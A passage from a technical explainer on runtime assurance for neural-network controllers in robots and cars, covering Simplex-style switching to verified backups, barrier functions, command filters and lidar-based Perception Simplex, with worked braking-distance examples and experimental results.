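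The researchers tried the design on an inverted pendulum, a pole that a motor must keep upright, and on a small four-wheeled rover that steered itself along a corridor.

| | Pendulum | Rover |
|---|---|---|
| Control period | 4 ms | 100 ms |
| Safe domain | Real-time operating system on one core | Stripped-down Linux on two cores |
| Network's inputs | Two angles and their rates of change | Three lidar distances |
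| Network's size | 769 parameters | About 10,700 parameters |
| Measured time per cycle | 0.29 to 3.98 ms in 10,000 samples | Consistently under 100 ms in 3,000 samples |

The pendulum's slowest control cycle, including the network's computation and the trip between domains, took 3,976 of the 4,000 microseconds available, nearly 14 times as long as the fastest. A longer test might well have found a cycle that overran. The design can tolerate an overrun because the monitor checks whether a fresh command has arrived and can switch to the safe controller if none has. In another test, the network drove the pendulum towards instability after a strong push. The monitor switched to the safe controller and, once that had steadied the pole, returned control to the network.

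On the rover, the safe domain limits the speed according to the distance to the nearest obstacle. The outer zone allows 1.5 metres per second and the middle zone allows 1. The inner zone triggers a stop that a person must acknowledge before the network can drive again. The researchers first sent the rover towards a wall at close to its top speed of 3 metres per second, and the zones stopped it in time. When they then threw a cardboard box in front of the moving rover, the safe domain issued a stop command within one 100-millisecond lidar cycle.

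Messages between the domains added little delay. In 10,000 trials with 64-byte messages, more than 99% of round trips took 10 microseconds or less.

A simulated attack doubled the network's speed commands, to a maximum of 2 metres per second. The rover weaved between the walls, and the zones repeatedly cut its speed, but it finished the 20-metre course without a safety stop. Nesti and colleagues concede that this may not count as a proper cyber-attack. The simulated attacker changed a number that the rich domain was already set up to accept, and never tried to break into the safe domain. The test is therefore good evidence for the speed caps but provides little evidence about the hypervisor.

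Both networks were also tiny and ran on ordinary processor cores. The researchers left larger networks that run on accelerators to future work, so the experiments did not test the platform under memory traffic like that on the DGX Spark.

### Limits on the commands themselves

Partitioning stops a fault from spreading through the computer, but the machine can still act on a wrong output. A network that misclassifies a shadow as a bend can stay within its own memory, finish on time and send its steering command with a valid checksum, so none of the mechanisms described so far would block the command.

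A limiter in the safe domain can at least restrict what the command does. A range limit caps its size, and a rate limit caps how fast it may change. The right cap on steering depends on speed. A car at speed v on a curve of radius r has a lateral (sideways) acceleration of a = v²/r, so a cap on lateral acceleration sets the tightest curve the car can follow:

r = v²/a

A cap of 3 metres per second squared on lateral acceleration allows curves down to a radius of 300 metres at 30 metres per second, and down to 33 metres at 10 metres per second. The limiter therefore needs a trustworthy speed measurement, because a reading that is too low would make it permit dangerously sharp steering.

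Even within this cap, the car can leave its lane quickly. If it is travelling straight and the network commands the full 3 metres per second squared, the sideways distance after t seconds is approximately

d = ½at²

The car moves 1 metre sideways in about 0.8 seconds. A 1.8-metre-wide car centred in a 3.5-metre lane has only 0.85 metres on each side, so it is already over the line. Every command was within the limit, but the limiter does not bound their accumulated effect.

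If a rate limit keeps lateral acceleration from rising by more than 3 metres per second squared each second, the car takes about 1.26 seconds to move 1 metre sideways, nearly half a second longer than without the limit. Lowering the cap on acceleration lengthens the time only by the square root of the reduction. A cap of 1 metre per second squared, without a rate limit, gives about 1.4 seconds, but at 30 metres per second the car then cannot follow a curve with a radius below 900 metres. A tight cap can also block a swerve that would have avoided a collision.

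A command can be dangerous and still stay within any limit on steering or acceleration. An example is a command to continue straight at a steady speed when a lorry has stopped ahead.

The rover's zones handle this better because its speed cap falls as it nears an obstacle, so a long series of acceptable commands cannot drive it into a wall that the lidar detects. A comparable limit on steering would tighten as the car neared the edge of its lane. The safe domain would need its own measurement of the car's position in the lane. If it relied on the network for this, one perception error could produce both a wrong command and a limit loose enough to allow it.

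## How does a Simplex-style system decide when to take control away?

The rover's speed zones worked because they depended on where the rover was. The Simplex architecture generalizes this idea. At every check, the monitor determines whether the backup controller could still keep the machine safe if the learned component stayed in control until the next check. If not, the backup takes over immediately.

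### The switching rule

Lui Sha and colleagues devised Simplex in the 1990s for trying out new control software on systems that were already running, and a 1998 paper by Seto, Krogh, Sha and Chutinan presents it as a safe way to upgrade such systems. The new controller runs the machine while an older, trusted one stands by. In later designs, a neural network often takes the place of the new controller. Engineers treat the network as a black box in the safety proof, so they do not have to redo the proof when they retrain it.

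The monitor must switch to the backup while the backup can still recover, rather than wait until the machine is about to break a safety rule. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which has not hit anything yet but can no longer stop in time. Confusing the states that break no rule with the states from which the backup can recover makes a monitor switch too late, and *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (2026) calls this confusion a common error.

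Phan, Grosu and colleagues, in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, define the recoverable region exactly. Let s be the machine's state, U the set of unsafe states, and f(s, a) the state one time step after the machine carries out command a. The backup's command in state s is β(s). The recoverable region R is then the largest set of states that satisfies two conditions:

- R contains no unsafe state, so R ∩ U = ∅.
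- If s is in R, then f(s, β(s)) is also in R, so one more step under the backup never takes the machine out of the region.

The monitor must switch whenever the network's command a would put f(s, a) outside R. A machine that starts in R then carries out either a network command that keeps it there or the backup's command, which keeps it there by definition. It is therefore still in R at the next step, where the same argument applies.

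The size of the region from which the backup can recover depends on how strongly the backup can correct errors. For example, a machine's error might grow by 10% at every step unless a controller corrects it, and errors up to 10 might be harmless. Holding an error of 10 steady would take a correction of 1 per step. A backup limited to corrections of 0.8 can only reduce errors below 8, so if the error reaches 9, it is still harmless but the backup can't stop it from growing past 10. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* requires the backup to have more control authority than the learned controller because otherwise the backup could not undo what the learned controller had done.

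Phan and colleagues list several ways for a monitor to apply the rule. If the machine's behaviour is predictable, the monitor can simulate the network's command for one step. If it is less predictable, the monitor can compute all the states the machine might reach within the step. The monitor can also ignore the command and check only whether the machine is inside a smaller region, made by shrinking R by the greatest distance the machine can move in one step. This last method is safe and needs little computation, but it sometimes overrides a harmless command.

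### A car approaching a stationary obstacle

Suppose a network is driving a car towards a stationary obstacle at 20 metres per second, and the monitor checks the car every 0.1 seconds. Until the monitor switches, the network might accelerate the car at up to 3 metres per second squared. After the switch, the car holds its speed for 0.3 seconds until the brakes act, then slows at 6 metres per second squared.

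At each check, the monitor has to assume that the network will do its worst until the next one. That would raise the speed to 20.3 metres per second before the backup could step in. The distance the car needs is

D = vT + ½aT² + (v + aT)δ + (v + aT)²/(2b)

where v is the speed, T the time between checks, a the possible acceleration, δ the brake delay and b the braking rate.

| Stage | Dry road, 6 m/s² | Wet road, 4 m/s² |
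|---|---|---|
| Until the next check | 2.0 m | 2.0 m |
| Brake delay | 6.1 m | 6.1 m |
| Braking to a stop | 34.3 m | 51.5 m |
| Total | 42.4 m | 59.6 m |

On a dry road, the monitor must therefore switch when the obstacle is about 42 metres away. Braking from 20 metres per second takes 33 metres, and the other 9 metres allow for the delays and any acceleration the network commands.

On a wet road, the backup must take over about 60 metres from the obstacle, so a threshold derived for dry roads is too short. If the backup takes over at 42 metres, the car covers 6 metres before the brakes act and hits the obstacle at about 10 metres per second. This happens even though the monitor applies its rule correctly and the brakes work, because the rule uses the wrong value for the road surface. Engineers could use the wet-road threshold everywhere, but the monitor would then intervene about 17 metres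 earlier than necessary on dry roads.

The threshold also increases when checks are less frequent. With a check every 0.5 seconds, the dry-road threshold rises from 42 to 55 metres, because the network has longer to accelerate before the monitor can react. *Automating Recoverability Proofs for Cyber-Physical Systems with Runtime Assurance Architectures* (Nigam and Talcott, 2023) formalises the problems of proving that the monitor checks often enough and that the backup brings the machine back to a lower level of risk within a set time. Its method generates the proofs automatically using a solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical and arithmetic conditions can all be true at once.

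### How engineers compute the region

School physics is enough to find the recoverable region of a car braking in a straight line. Engineers need more general methods for an aircraft that can roll, pitch and climb. All of these methods require equations for how the machine moves.

One method uses a Lyapunov function, which resembles a measure of energy that keeps falling while the backup is in control. Hobbs and colleagues work through a case in which the backup acts on a mass like a damped spring. Let x be the distance from the rest position and v the velocity, and suppose that both must stay between −1 and 1. They use the function

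V = 1.2x² + 0.2xv + 1.1v²

Under the backup, V changes at a rate of −0.2x² − 2v², which is never positive. The curve V = 1 is an ellipse that fits inside the permitted square. A mass that starts inside the ellipse therefore stays there while the backup is in control, so every state with V ≤ 1 is recoverable.

Evaluating V takes almost no computing time, but the ellipse covers only about 69% of the square and leaves out some states from which the backup would recover. For example, if the mass is at rest at x = 0.95, the backup returns it to the centre without breaking either limit. V is 1.083 there, though, so the monitor would already have switched unnecessarily.

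Finding a Lyapunov function is usually the hard part. Software can search for one automatically when the equations of motion are polynomials, though Hobbs and colleagues rate the computation required as moderate to high. *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems* (2026) notes that a Lyapunov function is not easy to find for a system controlled by a neural network. Simplex avoids this difficulty because engineers need one only for the backup.

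A barrier certificate asks for less. It is a function h that is positive inside the region and zero on its edge, and the backup must keep it from falling any further once it reaches zero. For the braking car, leaving out the brake delay, a suitable function is

h = d − v²/(2b)

where d is the gap to the obstacle. Under full braking the gap shrinks by v metres per second, and the distance the car still needs for stopping shrinks at exactly the same rate. So h stays constant, and a car that starts braking with h at zero or above never hits the obstacle. The machine does not have to settle at a rest point, as it does with a Lyapunov function, but engineers still have to find h.

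Reachability analysis computes which states the machine can reach. Engineers can do this in advance by solving the Hamilton-Jacobi equations on a grid of states, which closely approximates the true boundary of the reachable region. However, the amount of computation grows quickly with the number of variables. A grid with 100 points per variable has 10,000 points for two variables and a trillion for six.

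The monitor can instead simulate the backup's manoeuvre while the machine is running. It starts from the state that the network's next command would produce, and checks that the machine stays within the limits and ends in a small set of states known to be safe. A car might end at a standstill and an aircraft in a holding circle. This avoids computing the whole region in advance, and a new obstacle changes only the inputs to the simulation. In Hobbs and colleagues' simulations of a vehicle heading for a wall, this approach switched at almost the same point as a region computed in advance.

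A simulation of this kind becomes less reliable as the manoeuvre gets longer, because errors in the model and the measurements grow over time. The monitor can allow for these errors by tracking a set of possible states instead of one path. To keep the calculation manageable, it encloses the set in a simple shape at every step. The shape is always a little too large, and Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) explain in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* that the excess accumulates. Eventually the predicted set includes unsafe states that the machine would not have reached, and the monitor intervenes needlessly.

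Whichever method engineers choose, the computer can only check at intervals, so each result is slightly out of date by the time the next one arrives. *Compiling Spatial Certificates into Temporal Contracts for Latency-Aware Control* (2026) proposes calculating in advance how long each result stays valid. At run time, the scheduler then only has to obtain a new result before the old one expires or start the fallback, and it needs no model of the machine to do this.

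### Giving control back

In the traditional Simplex design, the backup stays in control for good once it has taken over. That is safe, but the machine may never finish its task. If the monitor instead returns control as soon as its switching condition clears, the machine is more likely to finish but may not stay safe.

In the dry-road example, the car begins to brake 42 metres from the obstacle. By the time it has slowed to 6.7 metres per second, it is 6.8 metres away, which is exactly the threshold at that speed. Just after this point, the monitor would hand control back to the network, which had been driving at the obstacle and could accelerate again. The monitor would then have to brake again. The car would not crash, but it would approach the obstacle in a series of jerks.

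Designers prevent this by making the condition for returning control stricter than the condition for taking it away. Neural Simplex offers two versions of the stricter condition. In one, the monitor simulates the network in control for a number of steps and returns control only if no switch would occur. In the other, the monitor returns control only when the machine is a set distance inside the switching boundary. Phan and colleagues found that the exact number of steps or distance made little difference in their experiments.

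Phan and colleagues also retrain the network while the backup is in control. The network keeps computing commands in "shadow mode", without affecting the machine. A simulator predicts the state each command would have produced one step later, and the training algorithm penalises commands that would have taken the machine out of the recoverable region. Training on the backup's own commands would have taught the network to imitate the backup, and it might have lost the performance that justified using a network.

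The safety proof does not rely on the retraining, because the monitor applies the same rule to the network's commands even if the network learns nothing or gets worse.

### Checking a plan instead of proving the backup

Traditional Simplex needs a backup that engineers have proved safe in advance. If the machine's equations and limits are linear, a standard calculation produces both the backup and the switching rule. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, point out that no direct method exists for nonlinear ones. Their design lets even the backup be unproven, because the monitor checks each of its plans before relying on it:

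1. The network proposes its next command.
2. The backup adds a sequence of commands to follow it. For the car, the whole plan might be 0.1 seconds of the network's acceleration, then full braking, then holding the brakes on.
3. The monitor simulates the plan. It accepts the plan only if the machine stays within its limits throughout and can safely repeat the last command for ever.
4. If the monitor accepts the plan, it stores it in place of the old one. If the plan fails, or the check runs out of time, the monitor keeps the old plan.
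5. The machine carries out the first command of the stored plan.

If the machine starts with a safe plan and the monitor never accepts an unsafe one, the machine always has a checked plan to follow, so it stays safe whatever the network and the backup produce. A bad backup then reduces performance, because the monitor rejects more of its plans and the machine spends more time braking. Mehmood and colleagues also prove that the network keeps control the whole time under ideal conditions, where its commands are always recoverable, the backup finds a safe plan whenever one exists, and the monitor accepts every safe plan.

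Black-Box Simplex allows engineers to use a neural network as the backup too. Mehmood and colleagues simulated 15 F-16s crossing a circle, flown by neural networks. Two collided when the networks flew by themselves, but with Black-Box Simplex all of the aircraft stayed at least 1,500 feet apart.

Jäger and colleagues object that checking plans at run time risks missed deadlines on small computers. Black-Box Simplex tolerates late checks by leaving the old plan in force, but if checks are often late, the system will often take control from a network that was behaving safely. An inaccurate model is more dangerous, because a monitor that simulates dry-road braking when the road is wet will store a plan that ends in a collision.

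The final command also has to be one the machine can safely repeat indefinitely. A car, for example, can hold its brakes on. For a group of fast fixed-wing aircraft, Mehmood and colleagues suggest flying in circles that do not intersect, which would give people time to intervene but would not land the aircraft.

### Barriers and command filters

A barrier function can also serve as the switching rule itself. Jäger and colleagues describe designs that estimate how far h could fall before the next check and switch if it could reach zero. The car shows how this works once the brake delay is part of the function:

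h = d − vδ − v²/(2b)

If the network accelerates at 3 metres per second squared from 20 metres per second, h falls at 30.9 metres per second. Of this, 20 comes from the closing gap, 10 from the growing braking distance, and 0.9 from the longer distance covered during the brake delay. Over 0.1 seconds h falls by about 3.1 metres, including a small correction for the rising speed. The monitor must therefore switch when h drops below 3.1 metres, which again corresponds to an obstacle 42 metres away. The check takes only a few multiplications. For more complicated machines, however, its quality is limited by that of the barrier function, and a cautious function makes the monitor switch early.

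A command filter uses the same function to correct the network's command instead of replacing it. At each step it solves a small optimisation problem, which is to find the command u closest to the network's command such that

dh/dt + γh ≥ 0

The constant γ sets how quickly the machine may approach the edge of the region. The filter allows almost any command far from the edge, where h is large, but at the edge it allows only commands that keep h from falling.

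Suppose the car's brakes act instantly and γ is 1 per second. The filter then permits a maximum acceleration of b(h/v − 1), where h is the gap minus the braking distance. If the car is travelling at 20 metres per second and the obstacle is 60 metres away, the filter cuts a commanded acceleration of 3 metres per second squared to 2. At 53 metres it permits no acceleration. At 43 metres it brakes at 3 metres per second squared, and at 33 metres it brakes fully. Passengers would feel the car slow gradually, whereas Simplex would leave the network in control for longer and then brake hard. A larger γ makes the filter act later and more abruptly.

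A filter built on a precomputed region does not need a backup controller to calculate its corrections. Hobbs and colleagues still recommend having one, because the optimisation may find no acceptable command, for example after a disturbance pushes the machine out of the region.

The two papers seem to disagree about chatter, meaning rapid changes in the command, because they describe different causes of it. Hobbs and colleagues say that filters eliminate chatter, and a filter does avoid the jump between two controllers with very different commands. Jäger and colleagues give chatter as a reason to prefer Simplex, since noisy measurements can make a filter's safety constraint switch on and off near the edge of the region, which also changes the command rapidly. They add that the optimisation is simple only when the machine's equations are linear in the command. For other machines, it is difficult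 to guarantee that the filter will finish in time.

They also reject blending, in which the machine carries out a weighted average of the two controllers' commands, because the average of two safe commands can be dangerous. If the network steers left around an obstacle and the backup steers right, an equal blend would send the machine straight into it.

Filters also reduce performance. *Recoverability, Not Invariance* (2026) notes that even filters designed to interfere minimally steer a machine away from the edge of its safe region, a serious drawback for a racing drone, which is fastest near its limits. The paper proposes certifying only the recovery mode, so that the everyday controller can be aggressive, learned or experimental and needs no model of its own. This is close to the original Simplex idea.

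### Several backups with different strengths

A single backup restricts the network to states from which that backup can recover. Jäger and colleagues use several backups, and the monitor allows the network's command if at least one of them could recover from the resulting state.

The system is for a delivery robot that must stay within 1 metre of its path. The candidate backups were 24 versions of a simple path-following controller, with different speeds and look-ahead distances. Analysing one version took about 100 minutes on a laptop. The researchers kept one version that drives at 1 metre per second and another that drives at 1.5 metres per second. The slower version recovers from more states.

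The analysis also produced a separate recoverable region for each range of path curvature. While the robot is driving, the monitor looks up the curvature of the path ahead and uses only the states that are recoverable on all upcoming curves, so it does not have to allow for a sharp bend on a straight pavement. Most of the computation is done beforehand, so the check took an average of 0.028 milliseconds on the robot's computer.

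To test the switching, the researchers simulated 1,000 runs for each arrangement and reversed the main controller's steering partway through. The robot stayed within 1 metre of the path every time. When the monitor switched, the robot was on average 0.44 metres off the path with both backups available, 0.41 metres with only the slower one and 0.39 metres with only the faster one. Having both backups let the main controller stray only a few centimetres further before the switch, but the robot also recovered more quickly than with the slower backup alone.

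Those simulations used the same equations as the proof. When the researchers added wheel slip and sensor noise, the robot strayed as far as 3.3 metres with a single backup. The monitor had been predicting the robot's position one control period (0.05 seconds) ahead. Keeping this simulated robot within its limit required predicting 0.5 seconds ahead, and keeping the physical robot within its limit in every arrangement required 0.75 seconds. The researchers found these values by experiment, so the original proof does not cover them.

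Backups that guard against different hazards can conflict. For example, an aircraft may have one backup for avoiding the ground and another for staying out of forbidden airspace, and climbing away from a hillside could take it into that airspace. Hobbs and colleagues describe a modular system that deals with the most critical danger first, as a pilot would, so it may enter the forbidden airspace to avoid the ground. A single integrated backup could look for a manoeuvre that avoids both, but it costs much more to develop.

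### What the guarantee assumes

All these designs require engineers to supply a state that the monitor can measure, a trustworthy model of how the machine moves, and a definition of the unsafe states.

Phan and colleagues assume that both controllers have access to the full state. When sensors measure only part of it, a computer can often reconstruct the rest from earlier measurements, but they warn that this is error-prone. For example, if the car's speedometer reads 18 metres per second when the car is doing 20, the monitor calculates a dry-road threshold of 35 metres instead of 42, and the car cannot stop in time. Engineers can add a margin for errors of a known size, but not for an obstacle that no sensor detects. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) lists such hazards among those that a monitor and backup cannot handle.

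The model also has to cover how people and objects around the car might move. The 42-metre threshold applies only to a stationary obstacle. If a cyclist is riding towards the car at 5 metres per second, the cyclist covers 19 metres before the car stops, and the threshold rises to about 61 metres. A monitor that allowed for every movement by every person nearby would hardly let the car move in a city, so engineers have to assume limits on what other people will do, and the proof does not apply if someone exceeds them.

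Finally, the monitor needs a definition of "unsafe" that it can calculate, such as "the gap to the nearest object is zero" rather than "the car is driving inconsiderately."

### Foundation models in the loop

Foundation models, such as those that interpret images and text together, are large networks trained on broad collections of data. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) propose placing them inside a Simplex architecture to help interpret the scene and plan. The open problems they describe show which of the three assumptions become hard to meet.

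The model of the machine's own motion carries over best from small networks to foundation models. A car needs the same distance to stop whichever is driving, provided the same limits apply to its acceleration.

"Unsafe" is harder to define, because people use foundation models for tasks that nobody has reduced to a formula. Zheng and colleagues cite keeping a safe distance and choosing a safe landing site. Both depend on context, and the requirements are scattered across regulations, operating procedures and expert judgement. A foundation model can help turn such texts into formal rules, but a well-formed rule may still omit an exception in the regulation. Zheng and colleagues therefore want people and independent tools to check every rule the model proposes.

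Engineers may also set a switching threshold from tests, for example by finding how uncertain the model tends to be shortly before it fails. Zheng and colleagues accept such thresholds as useful evidence but stress that they are not guarantees. These thresholds reflect only how the system behaved in the tests, whereas the car's 42 metres follow from stated assumptions about speed, delay and braking.

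The most serious gap is in the measured state. The monitor in Zheng and colleagues' design works from a symbolic world model, a list of objects, positions and relationships that neural perception helps to build. If perception leaves a pedestrian off the list, the monitor can apply its rule correctly and still let the car drive on, because the model shows a clear road. The researchers propose that the perception software report its uncertainty and mark what it cannot identify, so that the monitor can restrict the car in time. This helps when the software reports uncertainty or an unidentified object, but not when it reports an empty road with high confidence. The monitor needs its own measurements to catch that error, as the steering limiter did.

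## Can a backup without machine learning see well enough to take over?

The obvious objection to giving the monitor its own measurements is that no conventional program can supply them. Manufacturers use neural networks for perception because hand-written software does it much worse. If a conventional program could see well enough to back up the network, they could use it instead of the network.

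Engineers cannot avoid this problem by verifying the network. *Verifiable Obstacle Detection* (2022) calls fully verifiable networks for detecting real objects on the road "an elusive goal". *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) still describes verification methods as requiring too much computation for the large networks that cars use.

However, the backup has an easier job than the network. To drive a car through a town, the network has to tell a cyclist from a signpost, predict which way the cyclist will turn and choose a lane. The backup, like the lidar brake described earlier, only has to detect that something is in the way and stop the car in time.

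### How little the backup needs to know

Bansal, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Perception Simplex*, worked out what information about an obstacle a car needs in order to avoid it. They had looked at four fatal crashes of cars under automated control for which investigators had published reports. In each crash, the software had failed to register an obstacle or disregarded it, so the researchers set out to protect cars against that fault alone.

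To find a path that avoids every obstacle, the program needs the outline of the combined road area the obstacles occupy, but it does not need to identify them. A path that stays out of that area avoids them all. Identifying a shape as a cyclist still helps a planner predict where it will go.

An obstacle's height matters only for deciding whether the car fits under it, as with an overhead sign. The program can also ignore anything completely hidden behind another obstacle, because a car that stops before a wall cannot hit the traffic on the other side.

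The car needs to know how far away an obstacle is. If the program underestimates the distance, the car brakes early. Overestimating it is worse because the car may stop too late, so engineers need a firm upper limit on that error.

### A detector with a provable range

The researchers used Depth Clustering, an existing program that finds obstacles in lidar data using geometry. Lidar suits this approach because its error grows in proportion to distance, while the error from a pair of cameras grows with the square of distance.

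A rotating lidar has a vertical stack of lasers, so at each step of its rotation it records a column of points. The program works up the column from the lowest point, which it assumes is on the road. It measures the slope of the line between each point and the next. On a flat road the slope is close to zero. If the slope changes by more than 10 degrees, the program marks the upper point and every point above it as part of an obstacle.

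Suppose two beams hit the upright back of a van. The line from the last point on the road to the first point on the van slopes at some angle α, and the line between the two points on the van is vertical. The slope therefore changes first by α and then by 90° − α. These changes add up to 90°, so at least one is 45° or more, and the program will always mark the van as an obstacle.

The guarantee then depends mainly on height. The beams spread apart with distance, so an obstacle has to be taller to catch enough of them from further away. Bansal and colleagues summarise this with a straight line. The program always detects an obstacle at distance x if its height y satisfies

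y ≥ kx + b

where k and b depend on the lidar, its mounting height and the program's settings. If k were 0.01 and b were 0.1 metres, for example, the program would be certain to find an obstacle half a metre high within 40 metres, but one 30 centimetres high only within 20 metres.

This range sets a maximum safe speed, because the car must be able to stop within it. If the car brakes at a rate a after a delay L and has a distance D in which to stop, the limit is

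v = √((aL)² + 2aD) − aL

The limit for the simulated car was 17.71 metres per second, or about 64 kilometres per hour. The researchers assumed braking at 7.5 metres per second squared, a delay of 0.01 seconds, and an obstacle 0.75 metres high, to represent the back of a saloon car. These figures imply a guaranteed range of only about 21 metres, although the simulated lidar could measure distances up to 100 metres.

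This limit is optimistic. The delay covers computation but not the time the brakes need to take effect. Adding the 0.3 seconds from the earlier braking example lowers the limit to about 15.6 metres per second. The braking rate also assumes a dry road. At the earlier wet-road rate of 4 metres per second squared, the limit is about 13 metres per second even without the brake delay. To drive at 30 metres per second on a dry motorway, the car would need a guaranteed range of at least 60 metres, nearly three times what this lidar provides. A lidar with more beams would extend the range.

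### When the safety layer brakes

In Perception Simplex, the ordinary self-driving software drives the car, and a separate safety layer runs the geometric detector. The safety layer caps the speed and compares the obstacles the detector finds with the network's list. If the detector finds an obstacle that is missing from the list and that the car might hit before it could stop, the safety layer brings the car to a full stop.

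This comparison lets the network steer round an obstacle it has detected without the safety layer braking hard. But it also means that the guarantee covers only obstacles the network misses and does not cover bad decisions about obstacles it has detected. Bansal and colleagues give the example of a deer that jumps in front of the car. If the network misses the deer, the safety layer brakes. If the network then detects it, the safety layer releases the brakes, even if the car goes on to hit the deer. Bansal and colleagues argue that hitting the deer may be better than colliding with other vehicles, and that the safety layer cannot judge which is better. The simpler lidar brake described earlier would have stopped for the deer whether or not the network had detected it.

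### Tests on recorded and simulated roads

The researchers tested the detector on lidar recordings that the robotaxi company Waymo published for research. They randomly picked 16 clear-weather scenes, which contained 98,224 labelled obstacles. They removed obstacles that were too close for the roof lidar or posed no collision risk, which left 7,565.

An automatic comparison counted 7,402 of these as detected and 163 as possible misses. The researchers inspected the 163 by hand and found no real misses. They attributed 153 to labels that were too large or out of place, and the other 10 to one vehicle that the program had detected in pieces.

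The result supports the geometry, but many of the 7,565 cases are repeat views of the same vehicle or person, because the labels count an object again in each frame. The people who judged the doubtful cases had also designed the system. The test measured only misses, so it does not show how often the detector would have stopped the car unnecessarily.

They then ran 2,400 simulations in which a car started 10 to 100 metres from a stationary vehicle, at 5 to 40 metres per second. In a third of the runs, they removed the vehicle from the network's output. At starting speeds below 17.71 metres per second, the car with the safety layer had the same outcomes as an ideal car that braked fully from the start. Above that speed, it had more collisions than the ideal car, because it was no longer certain to detect the vehicle in time.

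### Where the lidar guarantee stops

The proof assumes that every beam that hits something solid within range returns to the sensor. This assumption can fail in fog, smoke or rain, or when a surface absorbs or reflects light very strongly, like the wet black coat in the earlier example. Bansal and colleagues calculate, as a rule of thumb, that the lidar's range falls tenfold in haze and a hundredfold in dense fog. A lidar with a 75-metre range would reach 7.5 metres in haze, which limits the car to about 10 metres per second on a dry road. In dense fog it would reach 75 centimetres, so the car could hardly move.

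The proof also covers only the part of the program that separates obstacles from the road. Later steps group the points into objects and filter out noise to reduce false alarms. If a filter discarded a real obstacle as noise, the car could hit it even though the proof still held. The researchers list this among the main limitations of their work.

*Synergistic Perception and Control Simplex for Verifiable Safe Vertical Landing* (2023) applies the method beyond cars, using the same geometry to check an air taxi's landing site. While the site is out of the lidar's range, the program can treat every return as an obstacle because the ground is too far away to produce a return.

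### Letting the safety layer use some of the network's output

Perception Simplex ignores lanes, so it may make an emergency stop for a car parked beside the vehicle's path. Bansal and colleagues try to reduce such unnecessary interventions in Synergistic Simplex by letting the two layers exchange information.

In one design, the safety layer sends the location of a missed obstacle to the network's planner, which then makes a new plan. The car follows the new plan only if it passes the safety check, and otherwise brakes. This preserves the safety guarantee, as in other Simplex designs.

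Information going the other way is more controversial, because safety standards keep unverified outputs out of the safety layer. The researchers allow an exception that depends on how an output relates to the protected function, which here is the network's obstacle detection:

- **Upstream outputs** feed into obstacle detection, and the safety layer must not use them. For example, a preprocessing step might erase a pedestrian from the sensor data, so that the network misses them. If the safety layer used the same processed data, it could miss the pedestrian too.
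- **Independent outputs** neither feed into obstacle detection nor depend on it. The safety layer may use these, and the researchers choose lane detection.
- **Downstream outputs**, such as a planned path, depend on obstacle detection. Using them would create a loop that the proof cannot handle, so the researchers exclude them for now.

When the safety layer has lane information, it brakes for a missed obstacle in the car's own lane, releases the throttle for one in an adjacent lane, and ignores any further away.

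The researchers argue that relying on lane detection adds no new assumption. A self-driving car that misjudges its lane can drift into oncoming traffic whatever the safety layer does, so the car already needs correct lane detection, just as it needs working brakes. The guarantee applies only when obstacle detection is the only function at fault, and relying on lane detection leaves it unchanged in that case.

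If lane detection also fails, however, Synergistic Simplex is more dangerous than Perception Simplex. Suppose a lane fault has a 50% chance of causing a crash by itself and a 50% chance of misleading the safety layer, and a missed obstacle has a 50% chance of causing a crash if no safety layer intervenes. When both faults occur, the paper's formulas give a 75% chance of a crash for the network alone, 50% with Perception Simplex and 62.5% with Synergistic Simplex.

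How much this matters depends on how often the two faults occur together. The study's definition of independence does not make that rare, because it requires only that neither function uses the other's output, so both may depend on the same sensors. In the experiments, one network produced both the lane estimates and the obstacle detections from the same camera and lidar data. If low sun spoiled the camera image, the network might miss a stopped car and also misplace the lane boundary, and the safety layer would then only release the throttle.

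### The CARLA and nuPlan experiments

The researchers tested using lane information in CARLA, a driving simulator, on roads with no traffic in clear daylight. To imitate a network that had missed an obstacle, they recorded the network's commands on an empty road and replayed them with a parked obstacle added. They ran each arrangement 10 times per scenario.

| | Obstacle in the car's lane | Obstacle in a neighbouring lane |
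|---|---|---|
| Network alone | Collided in every run | 10 of 10 runs completed, in 10.5 s on average |
| Perception Simplex | No collisions, no runs completed | 1 of 10 completed, in 15.3 s |
| Synergistic Simplex, lane information only | No collisions, no runs completed | 7 of 10 completed, in 15.1 s on average |

No car hit the obstacle in the neighbouring lane, so every emergency stop there was needless. Lane information prevented most of these stops, and the rest happened when the obstacle appeared to stick out slightly into the car's lane. The completed runs still took almost 50% longer than with the network alone, because releasing the throttle slowed the car.

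The driving network in CARLA could not accept instructions from the safety layer, so the researchers tested requests for a new plan separately, in the nuPlan simulator. The car completed 29 of 39 runs (74%) with an undetected obstacle in its lane. The requests worked when the planner began a lane change before the car reached the point where the safety layer would have braked.

The complete design has therefore never run as one system. The researchers also assumed correct lane detection throughout, so they did not test the combination of faults in which Synergistic Simplex does worse than its predecessor. Their results show that lane information makes the car more useful, but the claim that relying on it is safe still depends on the argument about independence.

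The guarantee in both designs also assumes that the sensors work correctly and that obstacles are stationary. It still holds if an obstacle is moving away from the car, because that leaves more room to stop, and the researchers conclude that the designs suit motorways where a barrier separates oncoming traffic. But a slower car that cuts in just ahead may already be too close when it enters the lane, and the guarantee doesn't cover a pedestrian who steps off the kerb. The safety layer would still brake for the pedestrian if it detected a possible collision, but nobody has proved that the car would stop in time.

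A conventional backup can therefore detect solid, stationary obstacles well enough to stop a car in reasonable weather at urban speeds. That is enough for a machine whose safe state is standing still. Companies that sell automated driving usually want the backup to do more, such as steer the car to the roadside or keep driving, and these tasks require much of the perception that led manufacturers to use neural networks.

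### Mobileye's two perception channels

Mobileye, an Israeli company that supplies driver-assistance chips and software, builds one perception channel that uses only cameras and another that uses only radar and lidar. According to Mobileye's *True Redundancy*, each channel builds a complete model of the surroundings, whereas many cars combine data from all their sensors into a single model. Mobileye has run separate test fleets, some using only cameras and others only radar and lidar, to show that a car can drive with either channel alone.

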